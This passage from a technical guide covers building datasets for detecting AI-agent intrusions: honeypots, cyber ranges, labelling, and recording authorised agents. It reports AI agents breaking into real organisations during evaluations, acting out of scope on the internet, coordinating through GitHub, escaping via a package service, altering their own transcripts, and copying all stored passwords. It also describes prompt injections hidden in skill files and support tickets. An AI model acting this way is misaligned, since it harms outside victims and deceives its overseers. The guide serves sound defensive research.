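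The comparison always picks the nearest known model, which is a weakness on the open internet, where the attacker's actual model may be missing from the collection. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies browsing agents, lets its classifier answer "unknown" and tests that option by leaving each agent out of training in turn. A honeypot needs a similar option because new models appear every few weeks.

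### An earlier study with a higher score

*Trace*, by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), identified the model family behind an attack from the shell commands run on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it was right in 98 percent of sessions. Their own figure of 90 percent is not directly comparable, because it measures accuracy on a different task.

The classifier in *Trace* chose among seven models, each from a different family, so random guessing would be right 14 percent of the time. The 15 models in the newer study include close relatives, such as two versions each of DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3. *Trace* also drew its training and test sessions from the same hacking exercise, so its classifier may have learned how each model handles that one exercise. *Trace* used commands as evidence, while Pasquini and colleagues used declared names and prose.

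Commands may well be the better evidence for a security team, because an intruder has to run them on any server, while few real services require a risk assessment. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same runs. Pasquini and colleagues have suitable data, because one of their traps records every shell command, but they have not yet tried to identify models from those commands.

### Gaps and biases in honeypot data

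Identifying a visitor's model or harness doesn't show that the visitor is an intruder, because programmers use the same software for ordinary work. Every visitor in the shibboleth experiments was an attacking agent, so the results give no false-positive rate for staff, scripts or authorised agents. *Known By Their Actions* likewise assumes that whoever runs the website already knows the visitor is automated. Model and harness names are more useful for filling in records, linking attacks by the same operator, and choosing which agents to use in staged attacks.

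Internet-facing decoys also record mainly opportunistic attackers, who scan widely and try whatever they find. An intruder who has chosen one company and bought an employee's password has no reason to visit an unrelated decoy. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge this limit and say that attackers of better-protected targets may use more sophisticated methods. Some agents also recognise decoys, so honeypot data may underrepresent more capable attackers.

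Honeypot recordings can differ from a company's telemetry. Cowrie normally imitates a shell instead of running one, so an attacker's commands start no real processes, and the logs can't show which process started which. A lone decoy also has no neighbouring machines for an agent to move to. If a team takes all its attacks from honeypots and all its harmless sessions from working servers, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising the honeypot. To prevent this, the team should build its decoys from the same system images as its real servers, use the same recorders on both, and also run some harmless sessions on the decoys.

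## Staging attacks with AI agents in a cyber range

A cyber range is an isolated copy of a network in which a team stages attacks and records them. The team picks the attacker, so it knows the model, harness and objective. It also owns the victim's machines, so it can keep all their logs. Incident reports and honeypots rarely provide both the attacker's details and the victim's full logs. But the team has to invent the network, the staff and the attacker's instructions, and a detector may learn their quirks instead of the signs of an attack.

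### Building the network and closing its exits

The network should be large and varied enough that an intruder has to explore it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began with public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker hunts for a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI then built its own ranges, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

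A smaller team can start from a public practice network. Palmer and Chen, writing for Elastic, based their range on GOAD, a deliberately vulnerable Windows network. But public networks have published solutions, and a model may have been trained on them. One sign of this is that the agent goes straight to a machine or account whose name no earlier command has revealed. The team can keep the agent from using those solutions by changing the network's names, passwords and layout.

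Palmer and Chen also set the security software on their machines to report attacks without blocking them. If the software blocked everything it recognised, many recordings would stop after a few commands. A few runs with blocking switched on are still useful because they show how agents react to being blocked.

Before the first run, the team has to check that agents can't reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but nobody had checked, and a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

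In one challenge, the invented target company shared its name with a real website, and four runs attacked the real company. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing, so a team can't rely on victims to report attacks that escape the cyber range.

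AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Security staff noticed only when general monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. AISI is now tightening network controls and adding real-time monitoring of each evaluation.

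The team should block all outgoing traffic by default, then test the block by trying to connect out from every machine, including the one that runs the harness. If the harness needs a commercial model, the team can allow that one connection through a proxy that the agent's commands can't use. Invented companies should have addresses ending in `.test`, a suffix nobody can register. Agents can get their tools from a local copy of the package registry, but that copy needs monitoring too, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service.

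The prompt should also state which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks this alone might have kept Claude off the internet in its incidents. The network should still be closed, because an agent can ignore or misread the prompt.

### Simulating users and recording everything

An intruder can hide among the ordinary logins, file openings and remote sessions that staff produce, so a cyber range without this activity makes detection look easier than it is. *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), a dataset published in May by the Swedish university KTH, shows how large this effect is. It covers repeated two-hour attacks on a fictional network of 37 machines in Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI).

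In some episodes, programs simulated staff by exchanging emails, opening files and using internal websites on a schedule. A simulated administrator also sometimes ran commands on other machines. Every 30 seconds, software collected new alerts and translated them into named attack steps, such as guessing a password. To measure false positives, the experimenters ran this software for several two-hour periods with no attacker present.

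For each kind of attack step, the probability of a false report in any one time step was 1.7 percent without simulated users and 3.3 percent with them. If every time step lasted 30 seconds, there would be about four false reports of each kind in two hours without simulated users, and about eight with them. Testing only without simulated users would therefore have understated the false alarm rate by about half. Even the higher rate may be too low for a real company, because real staff don't follow a script and some now run AI agents.

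*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), by contrast, describes a lab dataset collected while nobody else was using the machines. It covers 20 attack scenarios and five harmless ones on Linux and Windows. The lack of other activity makes labelling easy, but an investigator never has to separate an intruder's commands from those of a legitimate user working at the same time.

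A team needs to test whether the range records what happens on every machine. In Crate, every attack began on a machine that sent no logs to the monitoring system, so the defenders' records don't show what the attacker did there. A team can find such gaps by running the same short list of harmless commands on every machine and checking that each one arrives in the central log with its account, parent process and result. The log server should be on a separate network that the attacker can't reach, as it was in Crate, so that an agent can't delete or alter the evidence.

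### Choosing models, harnesses, objectives and starting points

The models should resemble those that attackers can use now. Some providers' safeguards block attack commands, and a team may first notice this when runs end after a few steps. The team can instead run open-weight models on its own machines or apply for special access. SpecterOps, a security company that helped build one of AISI's ranges, is in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026).

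The team should run each model in every harness where the software allows it. Otherwise, they can't separate the model's effects from the harness's, a problem Pasquini and colleagues had with Claude Opus 5. The harness's settings matter as much as the choice of harness, especially how much of the history the model sees.

Before any agent attempts an objective, someone should complete it by hand or with a script to confirm that a working route exists. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the attacks on outsiders, though some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. The team should keep failed runs, since real intruders also fail, but identify those that failed because of its own mistakes.

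Each attack starts from a machine and account that the agent already controls. The team should vary this starting point, for example between a web server, an employee's laptop and a stolen remote login. It should also record harmless sessions from the same starting points, so that the detector doesn't learn to identify attacks by account name.

### What 400 runs against one target showed

The largest published set of repeated runs covers four older models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each model 100 times against one deliberately vulnerable server with three services. All four used the same prompt and the same harness, which allowed up to 25 steps.

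| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Distinct strategies in 100 runs | Sampling temperature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 0.3 |
| Qwen | 25 | 69 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 1.0 |

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Erdem meant to run every model at 0.3, but the harness left the setting out of its requests to Claude, which ran at the default of 1.0. He therefore compares the variety of strategies only among the other three models.

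A "strategy" in this study is the sequence of stage names that the model attached to its commands, such as reconnaissance followed by an attack on the web service. Two runs count as different strategies even if the only difference is an extra step in one stage. The count of 98 strategies for GPT-4o-mini therefore overstates how different its attacks would look to a defender. In 82 of its 100 runs, it attacked the same service first.

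The timing varied much less. In runs that succeeded, the first successful exploit came on average at the fourth to sixth step, after about 15 to 30 seconds. A detector that needs several minutes of activity would have raised its alert too late. But the server was deliberately vulnerable, and the prompt named the tools and listed the stages in order, so attacks on a company's network could take far longer.

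The harness also prompted a model to move on if it repeated itself or stayed too long in one stage of the attack, so a detector trained on these runs might learn the harness's schedule. Tools also accounted for most of the time between commands. The model's thinking took a median of 4.5 percent of a run for Gemini and 31.1 percent for Qwen, so command timing may reflect an agent's tools more than the agent itself.

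Qwen kept its whole history in memory, while the other three models saw only the opening messages and the latest ten. Qwen tried a password found on one service against another in 57 percent of runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49 percent, while Claude and Gemini never did. Erdem can't tell how much of this difference comes from the memory settings. The difference matters a lot for detection because trying a reused password leaves a login record.

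Erdem published the agents' run logs but lists no telemetry from the server. The data can help a team design its own runs, but it can't train a detector that works from a victim's logs.

### Running the attacks and labelling them

During a run, a person or a separate program should watch the traffic at the edge of the range and stop the run if anything gets out. Each run also needs a time limit. The team should vary this limit, because if every attack in a dataset ends after the same number of steps, a classifier can learn that number. In Erdem's study, 72 of GPT-4o-mini's runs continued until the 25-step limit.

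The best source of labels is the harness's log, which lists each command and when the harness ran it. The team matches these entries to the victim's telemetry by machine, time, command and parent process. In this invented example, `bash 8790` is the shell that the agent controls.

```
HARNESS LOG                             ENDPOINT LOG                              LABEL
02:14:19.40  cat /opt/billing/.env      02:14:19.48  cat, parent bash 8790        attack
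02:14:27.02  rm -r /srv (blocked)       nothing                                   no event
02:14:33.10  ./collect.sh               02:14:33.18  collect.sh, parent bash 8790 attack

02:14:33.90  tar, parent collect.sh       attack

02:14:34.05  logrotate, parent cron       harmless
02:14:41.55  ls /var/backups            nothing                                   recorder fault
```

Following parent processes avoids two labelling errors. If the team had labelled everything between 02:14:19 and 02:14:42 as an attack, it would have included `logrotate`, a routine job. CICIDS2017 has wrong labels for much the same reason. If the team had labelled only the commands in the harness log, it would have missed `tar`, which the agent's script started.

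The harness blocked the command in the second entry before it reached the victim. Erdem's harness likewise blocked about 14 dangerous commands, so a log of a model's requests can include commands that never ran. The command in the last entry ran but left no record, so the team has to repair the recorder before continuing.

Tracing parent processes misses some of the activity an agent causes. For example, an agent may schedule a job that runs an hour later, with the system's scheduler as its parent process. The team should keep recording after the agent stops, list every file, account and scheduled job the agent created, and label later activity that comes from them as the agent's.

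Network data allows an even closer match if the attack software records the identifiers of its own packets. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer's *GridStratLLM* (2026) does this for attacks that language models planned against a power-generation testbed. If a captured packet's identifier also appears in the attack scripts' record of changes, the packet came from the attack, so no one has to guess its origin from the time or address.

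The team then needs to check the labels. A complete run without an agent is a useful test, because the labelling program should find no attacks in it. A second person should label a random sample of events without seeing the program's labels. For a few runs, the team should compare the harness log with the endpoint log line by line, since OpenAI's agents had altered some of their own transcripts.

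Erdem's study includes a labelling error that these tests might not catch. During the Claude runs, Anthropic's service was overloaded and returned an error to 91 of 1,135 calls, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The harness recorded those errors as refusals, so an early draft of the study reported that Claude refused in 42 percent of runs. Erdem withdrew the figure after reading the full logs.

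All 91 entries contained the same error message and came back after half a second on average, while real answers took between 2.2 and 5 seconds. The outages also showed in the order of the runs, with Claude breaking into the web service in 84 percent of its first 50 runs and 54 percent of its last 50. A team should therefore plot its results by date. It should also record why each run ended, with separate values for an outage, a refusal, a time limit and a finished task, so that a provider's outage isn't mistaken for an attacker giving up.

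### Resetting the range between runs

After each run, the team has to undo everything the agent changed. Crate's operators restored the whole network from a snapshot before every episode and waited half an hour for it to settle. Without that wait, the recording would begin with a burst of activity from restarting services, which a detector could misclassify as part of the attack.

A reset also has to clear any data saved on the attacker's side. One of the tools in Erdem's study saved its findings between runs, and he did not clear them. Only two of the 400 runs started without saved results, and the others finished one step an estimated 5 to 30 seconds sooner. Harnesses that keep notes from earlier sessions could cause a larger problem. An agent using a password it hasn't yet found in the current run is a clear warning sign that information has carried over.

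Restoring a snapshot also can't remove what an agent left outside the range. One of AISI's agents posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Their runs weren't independent attacks, even if AISI had restored the range perfectly in between.

The order of runs also matters. Erdem finished all the runs of one model before starting the next, so the overload affected only Claude and made it look different from the other models. In Crate, the experimenters chose the settings of each episode at random. If a team shuffles its runs in the same way, an outage or a forgotten file will affect all the models about equally.

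### Which ranges release their logs

Several public datasets come from ranges, but the attacker in most of them is a script. In Crate, the attacker was Lore, a red-team tool that picks each action from a prepared pool. Lore ran in two configurations, one that took the shortest path to the target and another that explored more and was less predictable. The dataset's description calls its programs "autonomous agents", but Lore contains no language model, so the controller label should be "script".

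Unlike a language-model agent, Lore can't write a new command when one fails, so a detector trained on its logs may learn to recognize only the actions in Lore's prepared pool. The logs are still useful for testing recorders and labelling programs, and for measuring false alarms. A team with access to a range could run Lore and an AI agent from the same snapshot with the same objective, then see which traces differ.

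Anyone who uses the Crate logs for detection should start with the episodes that began at midnight, because no defender intervened in them. In many other episodes, a defending program disconnected or shut down machines partway through the attack. The experimenters also flagged episodes with known bugs, such as simulated users who switched machines on.

Two other collections combine attacks with simulated staff. The AIT Log Data Set covers eight small company networks with mail servers, file shares and remote access, and has labels for individual log lines. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) uses it as its main data. *The AInception Dataset* records a series of attacks on fictional military sites.

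| Dataset | Attacker | Harmless activity | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | Lore, a scripted tool | Simulated users in some episodes | Host and network events, attacker's action log |
| AIT Log Data Set 2.0 | Attack steps at known times | Simulated, continuous | Logs of many kinds, packet captures, line labels |
| AInception | AttackMate, an attack tool | Simulated users | Host logs, NetFlow, attack timelines, some labels |
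| GridStratLLM | Attack scripts directed by language models | One recording of normal operation | Packets, controller logs, prompts and plans |
| Erdem | Four language models | None | Agents' run logs |

GridStratLLM comes closest to a public recording of agentic attacks from both sides. It contains 436 attacks in just over 24 hours, with a different language model in each of its five attack recordings. But the attacks change signals in industrial equipment, so a detector trained on the data would learn little about shells, logins or stolen files. Some of the models' messages are also missing because of a recording fault. None of the five datasets combines an AI agent, an office network with simulated staff and full endpoint logs.

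AISI may have such data. It keeps transcripts of its agents' runs, and Ghanem's description of defensive tools suggests that at least some of its ranges also record the victim's side. Searches found no public telemetry from these ranges. Even a small release would be valuable, because AISI tests much newer models than Erdem did.

### Planning 900 runs

Suppose a team wants 4 models, 3 harnesses, 5 objectives and 3 networks, with 5 repeats of each combination:

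```
4 × 3 × 5 × 3  =  180 combinations
180 × 5        =  900 runs
```

At Crate's pace of eight episodes a day, running the networks one at a time, with a single copy of each, would take 113 days. The team could run several copies at once, but would still have to pay for the models, machines and label checking.

The repeats should be cut first. The table uses the earlier formula for effective sample size, again assuming a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of the same combination. It also assumes that different combinations are independent, which is optimistic.

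| Plan | Combinations | Repeats | Runs | Effective number | Days at 8 runs a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full design | 180 | 5 | 900 | 300 | 113 |
| Two repeats | 180 | 2 | 360 | 240 | 45 |
| No repeats | 180 | 1 | 180 | 180 | 23 |
| Fewer combinations, five repeats | 36 | 5 | 180 | 60 | 23 |
| One network per combination of the rest | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| Thirty repeats | 30 | 30 | 900 | 58 | 113 |

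Running each combination once instead of five times cuts the number of runs by 80 percent, to 180, and reduces the effective number by 40 percent. If the team kept the five repeats and reached 180 runs by dropping most of the combinations, it would get only a third as much information as it would from running every combination once.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target, to measure how often that model succeeds against that target. People building a detector gain more from variety than from repetition, as the last row of the table shows.

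A team that can afford only 60 runs can still use every model, harness, objective and network. It runs each combination of model, harness and objective on just one network, and rotates the networks. This is the plan for the first model:

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 | Objective 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
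| Harness 2 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
| Harness 3 | Network 3 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 1 |

For each additional model, every entry shifts to the next network. This pairs every model with every network, every harness with every objective, and so on for all other pairs of factors. The plan can't show whether a model behaves strangely only in one harness on one network, but few teams need to know that.

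If 60 runs are still too many, the team should next drop objectives that leave similar traces, such as searching for passwords on two different servers. It should keep the networks, because it has only three, and keep the harnesses for as long as possible, because they produce some of the most recognisable traces.

The 900 runs cover only three networks, which limits what they can show about new ones. Even if the three were a random sample of real networks and a detector worked well on all of them, it could still fail on up to 63 percent of new networks, according to the bound from the earlier section. Any leftover money is therefore better spent on a fourth network than on more repeats. The experimenters in Crate varied their network without building a new one by switching off randomly chosen machines before an episode, but the resulting versions were too alike to count as separate networks.

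A pilot of 10 combinations with 5 repeats each is worth running first, because it would let the team roughly estimate the correlation instead of assuming 0.5. If the correlation were 0.1, the full design would give as much information as about 643 independent runs, and the case for cutting repeats would be weaker. The pilot would also expose faulty recorders, impossible objectives and open exits before the team had spent most of its budget.

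The plan should allow for runs that produce little data. In Erdem's study, Qwen quit within three steps in 20 runs, and Gemini did so in 8. Such runs belong in the dataset, but a team that needs 60 recordings of agents moving through a network should schedule more than 60 attempts. The team also has to reserve time on the same machines for harmless sessions, including those of authorised agents.

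## Recording authorised agents and ordinary activity

Whether the detector is usable depends on the harmless sessions in the dataset. A classifier trained only on malicious agents may flag every agent. If the company's own coding and administration agents run 500 sessions a day, it could raise 500 false alerts a day. Labelling "agent" and "malicious" separately makes this fault visible, but correcting it requires recordings of authorised agents at work.

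### How existing rules react to authorised agents

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026. It counts the Windows machines on which activity started by an AI coding agent matched one of the company's detection rules. Counting machines instead of matches keeps one very active agent from dominating the figures.

Some of these rules are silent, meaning they record a match without blocking anything. Evasion, or hiding from security software, made up 38.5 percent of the silent hits. Command and control, which covers traffic resembling an intruder's link to an outside server, made up 34.0 percent, and execution of programs made up 11.1 percent. Among hits on the rules that block, credential access made up 56.2 percent and execution 28.8 percent. The most frequently triggered credential rule stops programs from decrypting login data saved in a browser. A popular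 add-on for coding agents decrypts this data when it automates a browser session.

These percentages are shares of the hits that agents caused. Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents, so readers can't calculate how often an agent triggers a rule.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports on alerts handled by Intezer, a security company that sorts alerts automatically. Of about 16.9 million alerts, roughly 73,000, or 0.43 percent, involved AI tools. Intezer classed 94.1 percent of these as noise, 5.8 percent as risky use without a compromise and 0.02 percent, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from a customer's own agent, and the ones Fishbein describes were phishing emails that misused the names of AI products.

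The growth figures are less clear. Fishbein gives the rise from February to June 2026 as 685 percent, or nearly eightfold, but later writes of 18-fold growth in six months. She also applies the 685 percent to both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts, but both could have risen by that much only if the total number of alerts had stayed level. The increase is plausible, but neither number is reliable enough to plan staffing around.

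CrowdStrike (2026) has a similar problem. In its press release, CrowdStrike said that leads (clues for its threat hunters) triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. In a blog post on the same report, it wrote instead that agents produce 2.5 times as many leads.

All three companies sell security products, and their data cover only activity that a rule had already matched. The data therefore omit authorised agents that triggered no rule, although a detector needs many examples of them.

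Intezer's figures also show why automated verdicts make poor labels. Its system rated 79.8 percent of the AI-related alerts benign, while its researchers classed 94.1 percent as noise, so at least 14 percent of the alerts were legitimate activity that the system had not rated benign. One rule at one customer produced 55 percent of all alerts with a "critical" verdict, because a developer's coding agent was using a Windows tool for unpacking files. A team that samples harmless alerts at random could collect the same event thousands of times, so it should cap the number it takes from any one rule, machine or agent.

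### What ANT contains

*ANT*, the public October 2026 dataset of traffic from machines that run agents, contains 276,417 network flows from 3,114 sessions covering 20 tasks. In 2,698 of the sessions, agents did legitimate work such as fixing software, answering questions from the web and booking trains in a simulated office.

In the other 416 sessions, which are the risky ones, agents wrote attack code, tried to break out of a restricted Python environment, or attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice website inside an isolated container. None of these sessions involved an intrusion into an organisation's network. The attacks on the practice website come closest, but they target one web application rather than a network of machines and accounts.

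To label behaviour, the researchers recorded the traffic and the harness's session log on a shared clock. They split the traffic at the start of each logged step, and a DeepSeek model named the step, for example "web search" or "SQL injection". This produced 40,049 segments with 3,295 distinct names, and a clustering program merged the names into 47 groups. The researchers revised the names and groups with AI assistance until a check of 2,000 samples found no substantial errors. The groups still overlap heavily, scoring about 0.16 on a measure where 1 means clear separation and 0 means that neighbouring groups overlap, so some of the errors reported below may come from ambiguous labels.

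The researchers tested 13 existing methods, five for classifying encrypted traffic and eight for recognising which website someone is visiting. All 13 correctly classified more than 90 percent of the test sessions as risky or legitimate. But 189 of the 209 sessions were legitimate, so a program that never raised an alert would have been right 90.4 percent of the time. Seven methods missed more than half of the 20 risky sessions. Four of those seven caught nearly every attack on the practice website but none of the other risky sessions, whose network traffic looks like that of ordinary programming.

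Rare behaviour caused further failures. Only the eight website methods were tested on naming each step, and they got 36 to 46 percent right. The ten most common groups made up 72 percent of the test segments but at least 91 percent of each method's correct answers. Repeating rare examples in the training data until every group had at least 200 did not close the gap. The rare groups include some that a defender would most want to recognise. The test set has 527 searches but only ten attempts to use credentials and five to exploit a flaw. With five examples, one error changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

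*ANT*'s legitimate tasks are also too easy for training an intrusion detector. None of them involves administering servers, running backups or scanning for flaws, so a company still has to record its own agents.

### Finding the agents and telling them apart

The recording plan starts with an inventory of authorised agents. It should record each agent's owner, harness, model, version, machines and permitted tasks, and whether the agent needs approval before it acts.

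An automatic scan will miss some agents and can report others that aren't installed. When an agent worked in short bursts, the scanner in *Detecting Shadow AI* found it in only 15 of 40 scans run at random times. The scanner never detected an agent that ran inside a Linux system on a Windows laptop. With an early version of its catalogue, it also reported traces of a GitHub Copilot command-line agent that wasn't installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same settings folder. The team should therefore repeat the scan, ask staff what they use and check each entry. The team should also list its own agents. A coding agent ran the experiments in *Detecting Shadow AI*, and the scanner at first attributed one of the test programs to that agent.

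Coding agents often run under the account of the person who started them, so their actions appear in the logs as that person's. Fishbein recommends running agents in containers or virtual machines, which limits what they can reach and makes their activity easier to distinguish from the user's. Giving each agent a separate account also lets the team find that agent's sessions without guessing. If the team moves agents into containers, it has to check that its recorders still capture activity there.

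Account names are useful for labelling but risky as an input to the detector. If every authorised agent's account name begins with "agent-" and no attacker's does, a classifier will learn the prefix. A better input is whether the account has an open task on that machine, provided the team can fill in this field for attacks as well.

Recording also has to continue across software updates. Several of Intezer's customers received ransomware alerts about the genuine installer for Claude's desktop application. At Sophos, a rule more than five years old began to match PowerShell commands written by agents, because agents format text in a way that attackers had used to disguise their own commands. A team that recorded only one quiet week could miss both kinds of activity. Teams should record before, during and after each update to a harness or model, and keep the old recordings while anyone still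 uses the old version.

### Hard harmless cases

Most sessions in a random recording are easy to recognise as harmless, so the team should also collect legitimate work that resembles an attack. The harmless twins in *Detecting Shadow AI* are one example. Another is an ordinary package installation, which both behavioural rules in that experiment also flagged.

| Harmless activity | What it resembles | Record that explains it |
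|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | An intruder looking for weak machines | Scan schedule and the scanner's address |
| Incident responder copying memory and logs | Theft of passwords and data | Case number and responder's account |
| Backup job | Bulk copying before data theft | Job schedule and destination |
| Agent retrying after errors | An intruder switching tools | Task, parent process and source of any download |
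| Agent automating a browser | Theft of saved passwords | Task and the add-on that started it |
| Software update | Ransomware | Publisher's signature and version |

The team can easily record agents retrying after errors by blocking a download, removing a permission or taking a server offline, and then giving an authorised agent an ordinary task. Incident responders are harder to record because they may work on a machine while the intruder is still active. The team has to label those sessions by account and parent process, because labelling by machine or time would mix the responder's activity with the intruder's.

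Authorised penetration tests follow the rule for staged attacks because the testers use real attack techniques. They are labelled "malicious: yes", with a note that the company approved the test. A company that doesn't want alerts during a test can suppress them for the testers' accounts on the agreed dates. Training the detector to ignore the techniques would make it miss real attackers who use them. A routine vulnerability scan can stay in the harmless half of the data as long as it only looks for flaws and doesn't exploit them.

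The hard cases should form a separate set, because mixing them with ordinary sessions distorts the false-positive rate. For example, if they make up 1 percent of real activity but half of the test set, a detector that flags 10 percent of them and 0.1 percent of ordinary sessions will have a false-positive rate of about 5 percent on the test set but only about 0.2 percent in real use.

```
Mixed test set:   0.50 × 10%  +  0.50 × 0.1%  =  5.05%
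Real activity:    0.01 × 10%  +  0.99 × 0.1%  =  0.20%
```

The mixed figure is about 25 times too high. A random sample of sessions gives the false-alarm rate the security team will see, and the hard set shows which kinds of work cause false alarms.

### Authorised agents that are hijacked or exceed their task

An agent's identity shows who runs it, but not whose instructions it is following. Suppose the authorised agent in the invented trace reads a support ticket in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the database password to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attack runs under its usual account, harness and parent process. A team that labelled sessions by account would label this one harmless.

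*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* tested a version of this problem in which a hijacked agent corrupts its own memory, instructions or settings. The logs correctly recorded the agent as the writer in all 21 attacks examined for this purpose and in all 21 matching harmless runs. The detectors had trouble telling the attacks from the harmless runs.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
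|---|---:|---:|
| STIDE (unfamiliar system calls) | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE (changed files) | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco (fixed rules) | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Decision tree (size and timing of writes, among other features) | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent updated its own files and none of the other harmless runs, so it was detecting updates instead of attacks. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it could classify only 23 of the 55 attacks. None of these detectors had information on whether the agent's task called for the change, so the team should store the task, any approvals and the material the agent read before it acted.

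*AgentSpy* (2026) offers a good pattern for recording hijacked agents. It gave a coding agent the same tasks with and without a malicious instruction hidden in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a particular job. The agent carried out the instruction in 18 of 25 runs, which were identified by a file that appeared only when the malicious script ran. Labelling all 25 runs as attacks would have made 28 percent of the labels wrong. The other seven runs are valuable harmless examples, and a separate field can record the failed attempt.

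Some hijacks leave no suspicious action to label. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* includes attacks that only stop an agent from finishing its task. Labels for these attacks have to come from the record of what the attacker planted.

An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. Fishbein describes one that copied every password stored on a Mac to a temporary file when it was trying to retrieve only the credentials it used. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an attacker's agent may behave much like a company's own agent trying to exceed its limits. He recommends checking what happened before and after an access attempt.

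The Mac case fits the labels "authority: outside" and "malicious: no". An alert on it would then count as a false positive, but many security teams would want to see it, so such cases should be scored separately. An agent that breaks into another organisation, as OpenAI's agents did in July, should be labelled "malicious: yes" even if no person ordered the attack, because the victim needs the same warning either way. Cases between these two need judgement, so two people should label them independently under a written rule.

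### Undetected intrusions in the harmless half

A recording of a live network may contain an intruder whom nobody has noticed. Suppose five of 10,000 sessions labelled harmless came from an intruder. For a classifier, that is only five wrong labels, which may do little damage. The damage can be greater for an anomaly model such as STIDE, because it may store a sequence as normal after a single occurrence.

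The intruder also distorts the test results. If a detector raises 20 alerts on these sessions and the intruder caused five of them, the team will count 20 false positives when there are only 15. The team may then adjust the detector until all 20 disappear, which trains it to ignore a real attack.

The team should investigate sessions that triggered an alert and remove only confirmed intrusions, rather than delete them all. Intezer's figures suggest that most such sessions on machines with agents are legitimate, and these are hard cases that the data should include. The team can also require a pattern to appear on several machines and days before an anomaly model treats it as normal. That would cause more false alarms about rare but legitimate jobs, and a patient intruder could still meet the requirement.

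Waiting for someone to discover hidden intrusions isn't practical either, because agents may change many times before that happens. The team can get a cleaner set of recordings for comparison by staging a few harmless sessions on a freshly restored cyber range. The five sessions above are only an illustration, because searches found no measurement of how often live recordings contain undetected intrusions.

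### Protecting staff data

Recording agents also means recording the people who use them. Commands can contain passwords and customers' names, and prompts may contain almost anything. The scanner in *Detecting Shadow AI* never reads prompts or the contents of files. It masks access keys and keeps only the host name when a setting contains an AI service's web address. The team should tell staff what it records and why, and it needs legal advice because workplace monitoring rules differ between countries.

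Leaving out the content doesn't make a recording anonymous. The best method tested on *ANT* correctly identified which of five kinds of task an agent was doing in 73 percent of sessions, using only packet headers, sizes, timing and similar features, with network addresses masked. *ANT* avoided the privacy problem by using public tasks and no real users' accounts, so its recordings lack the untidy work of real staff.

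An intrusion detector needs more detail than an inventory scanner. The team can replace each person's name with a code that stays the same throughout the dataset, so the detector can still detect when one account appears on two machines. The team should store the key linking codes to names separately and give access only to the few people who investigate alerts. The raw logs need similar protection. Correcting labels after a late discovery requires keeping the logs for many months, but privacy is a reason to delete them early, so the team should set a deletion date before it starts.

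Masking can also give a classifier a shortcut. If staff logs contain the word "MASKED" in place of passwords and the staged attack logs contain the original text, a classifier can separate the two groups by that word alone. The team has to run the same masking program over both sets of logs, then check that neither set contains marks that the other lacks.

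## Synthetic data and methods that need few examples

After staging attacks and recording its own agents, a team may have 30 attacks and 30,000 harmless sessions. A classifier trained on that mixture could be right 99.9 percent of the time by labeling every session harmless. The team can make more attack examples or choose a method that needs fewer.

### Copying and interpolating rare attacks

The easiest way to get more examples is to copy the existing ones. If the team copies each attack 1,000 times, the two classes carry equal weight in training, and the classifier can no longer ignore attacks. But the copies still describe only 30 attacks, and the classifier may memorise them. *Diffusion-Driven Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Enhanced DoS/DDoS Attack Classification* (2026) attributes this problem to this kind of oversampling. The team also has to split the data into training and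 test sets before copying anything, or copies of the same attack will end up in both, like the duplicates in KDD99.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new examples by interpolation. It takes one attack, a, finds a similar attack, b, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

```
new example = a + λ(b − a),   with λ between 0 and 1

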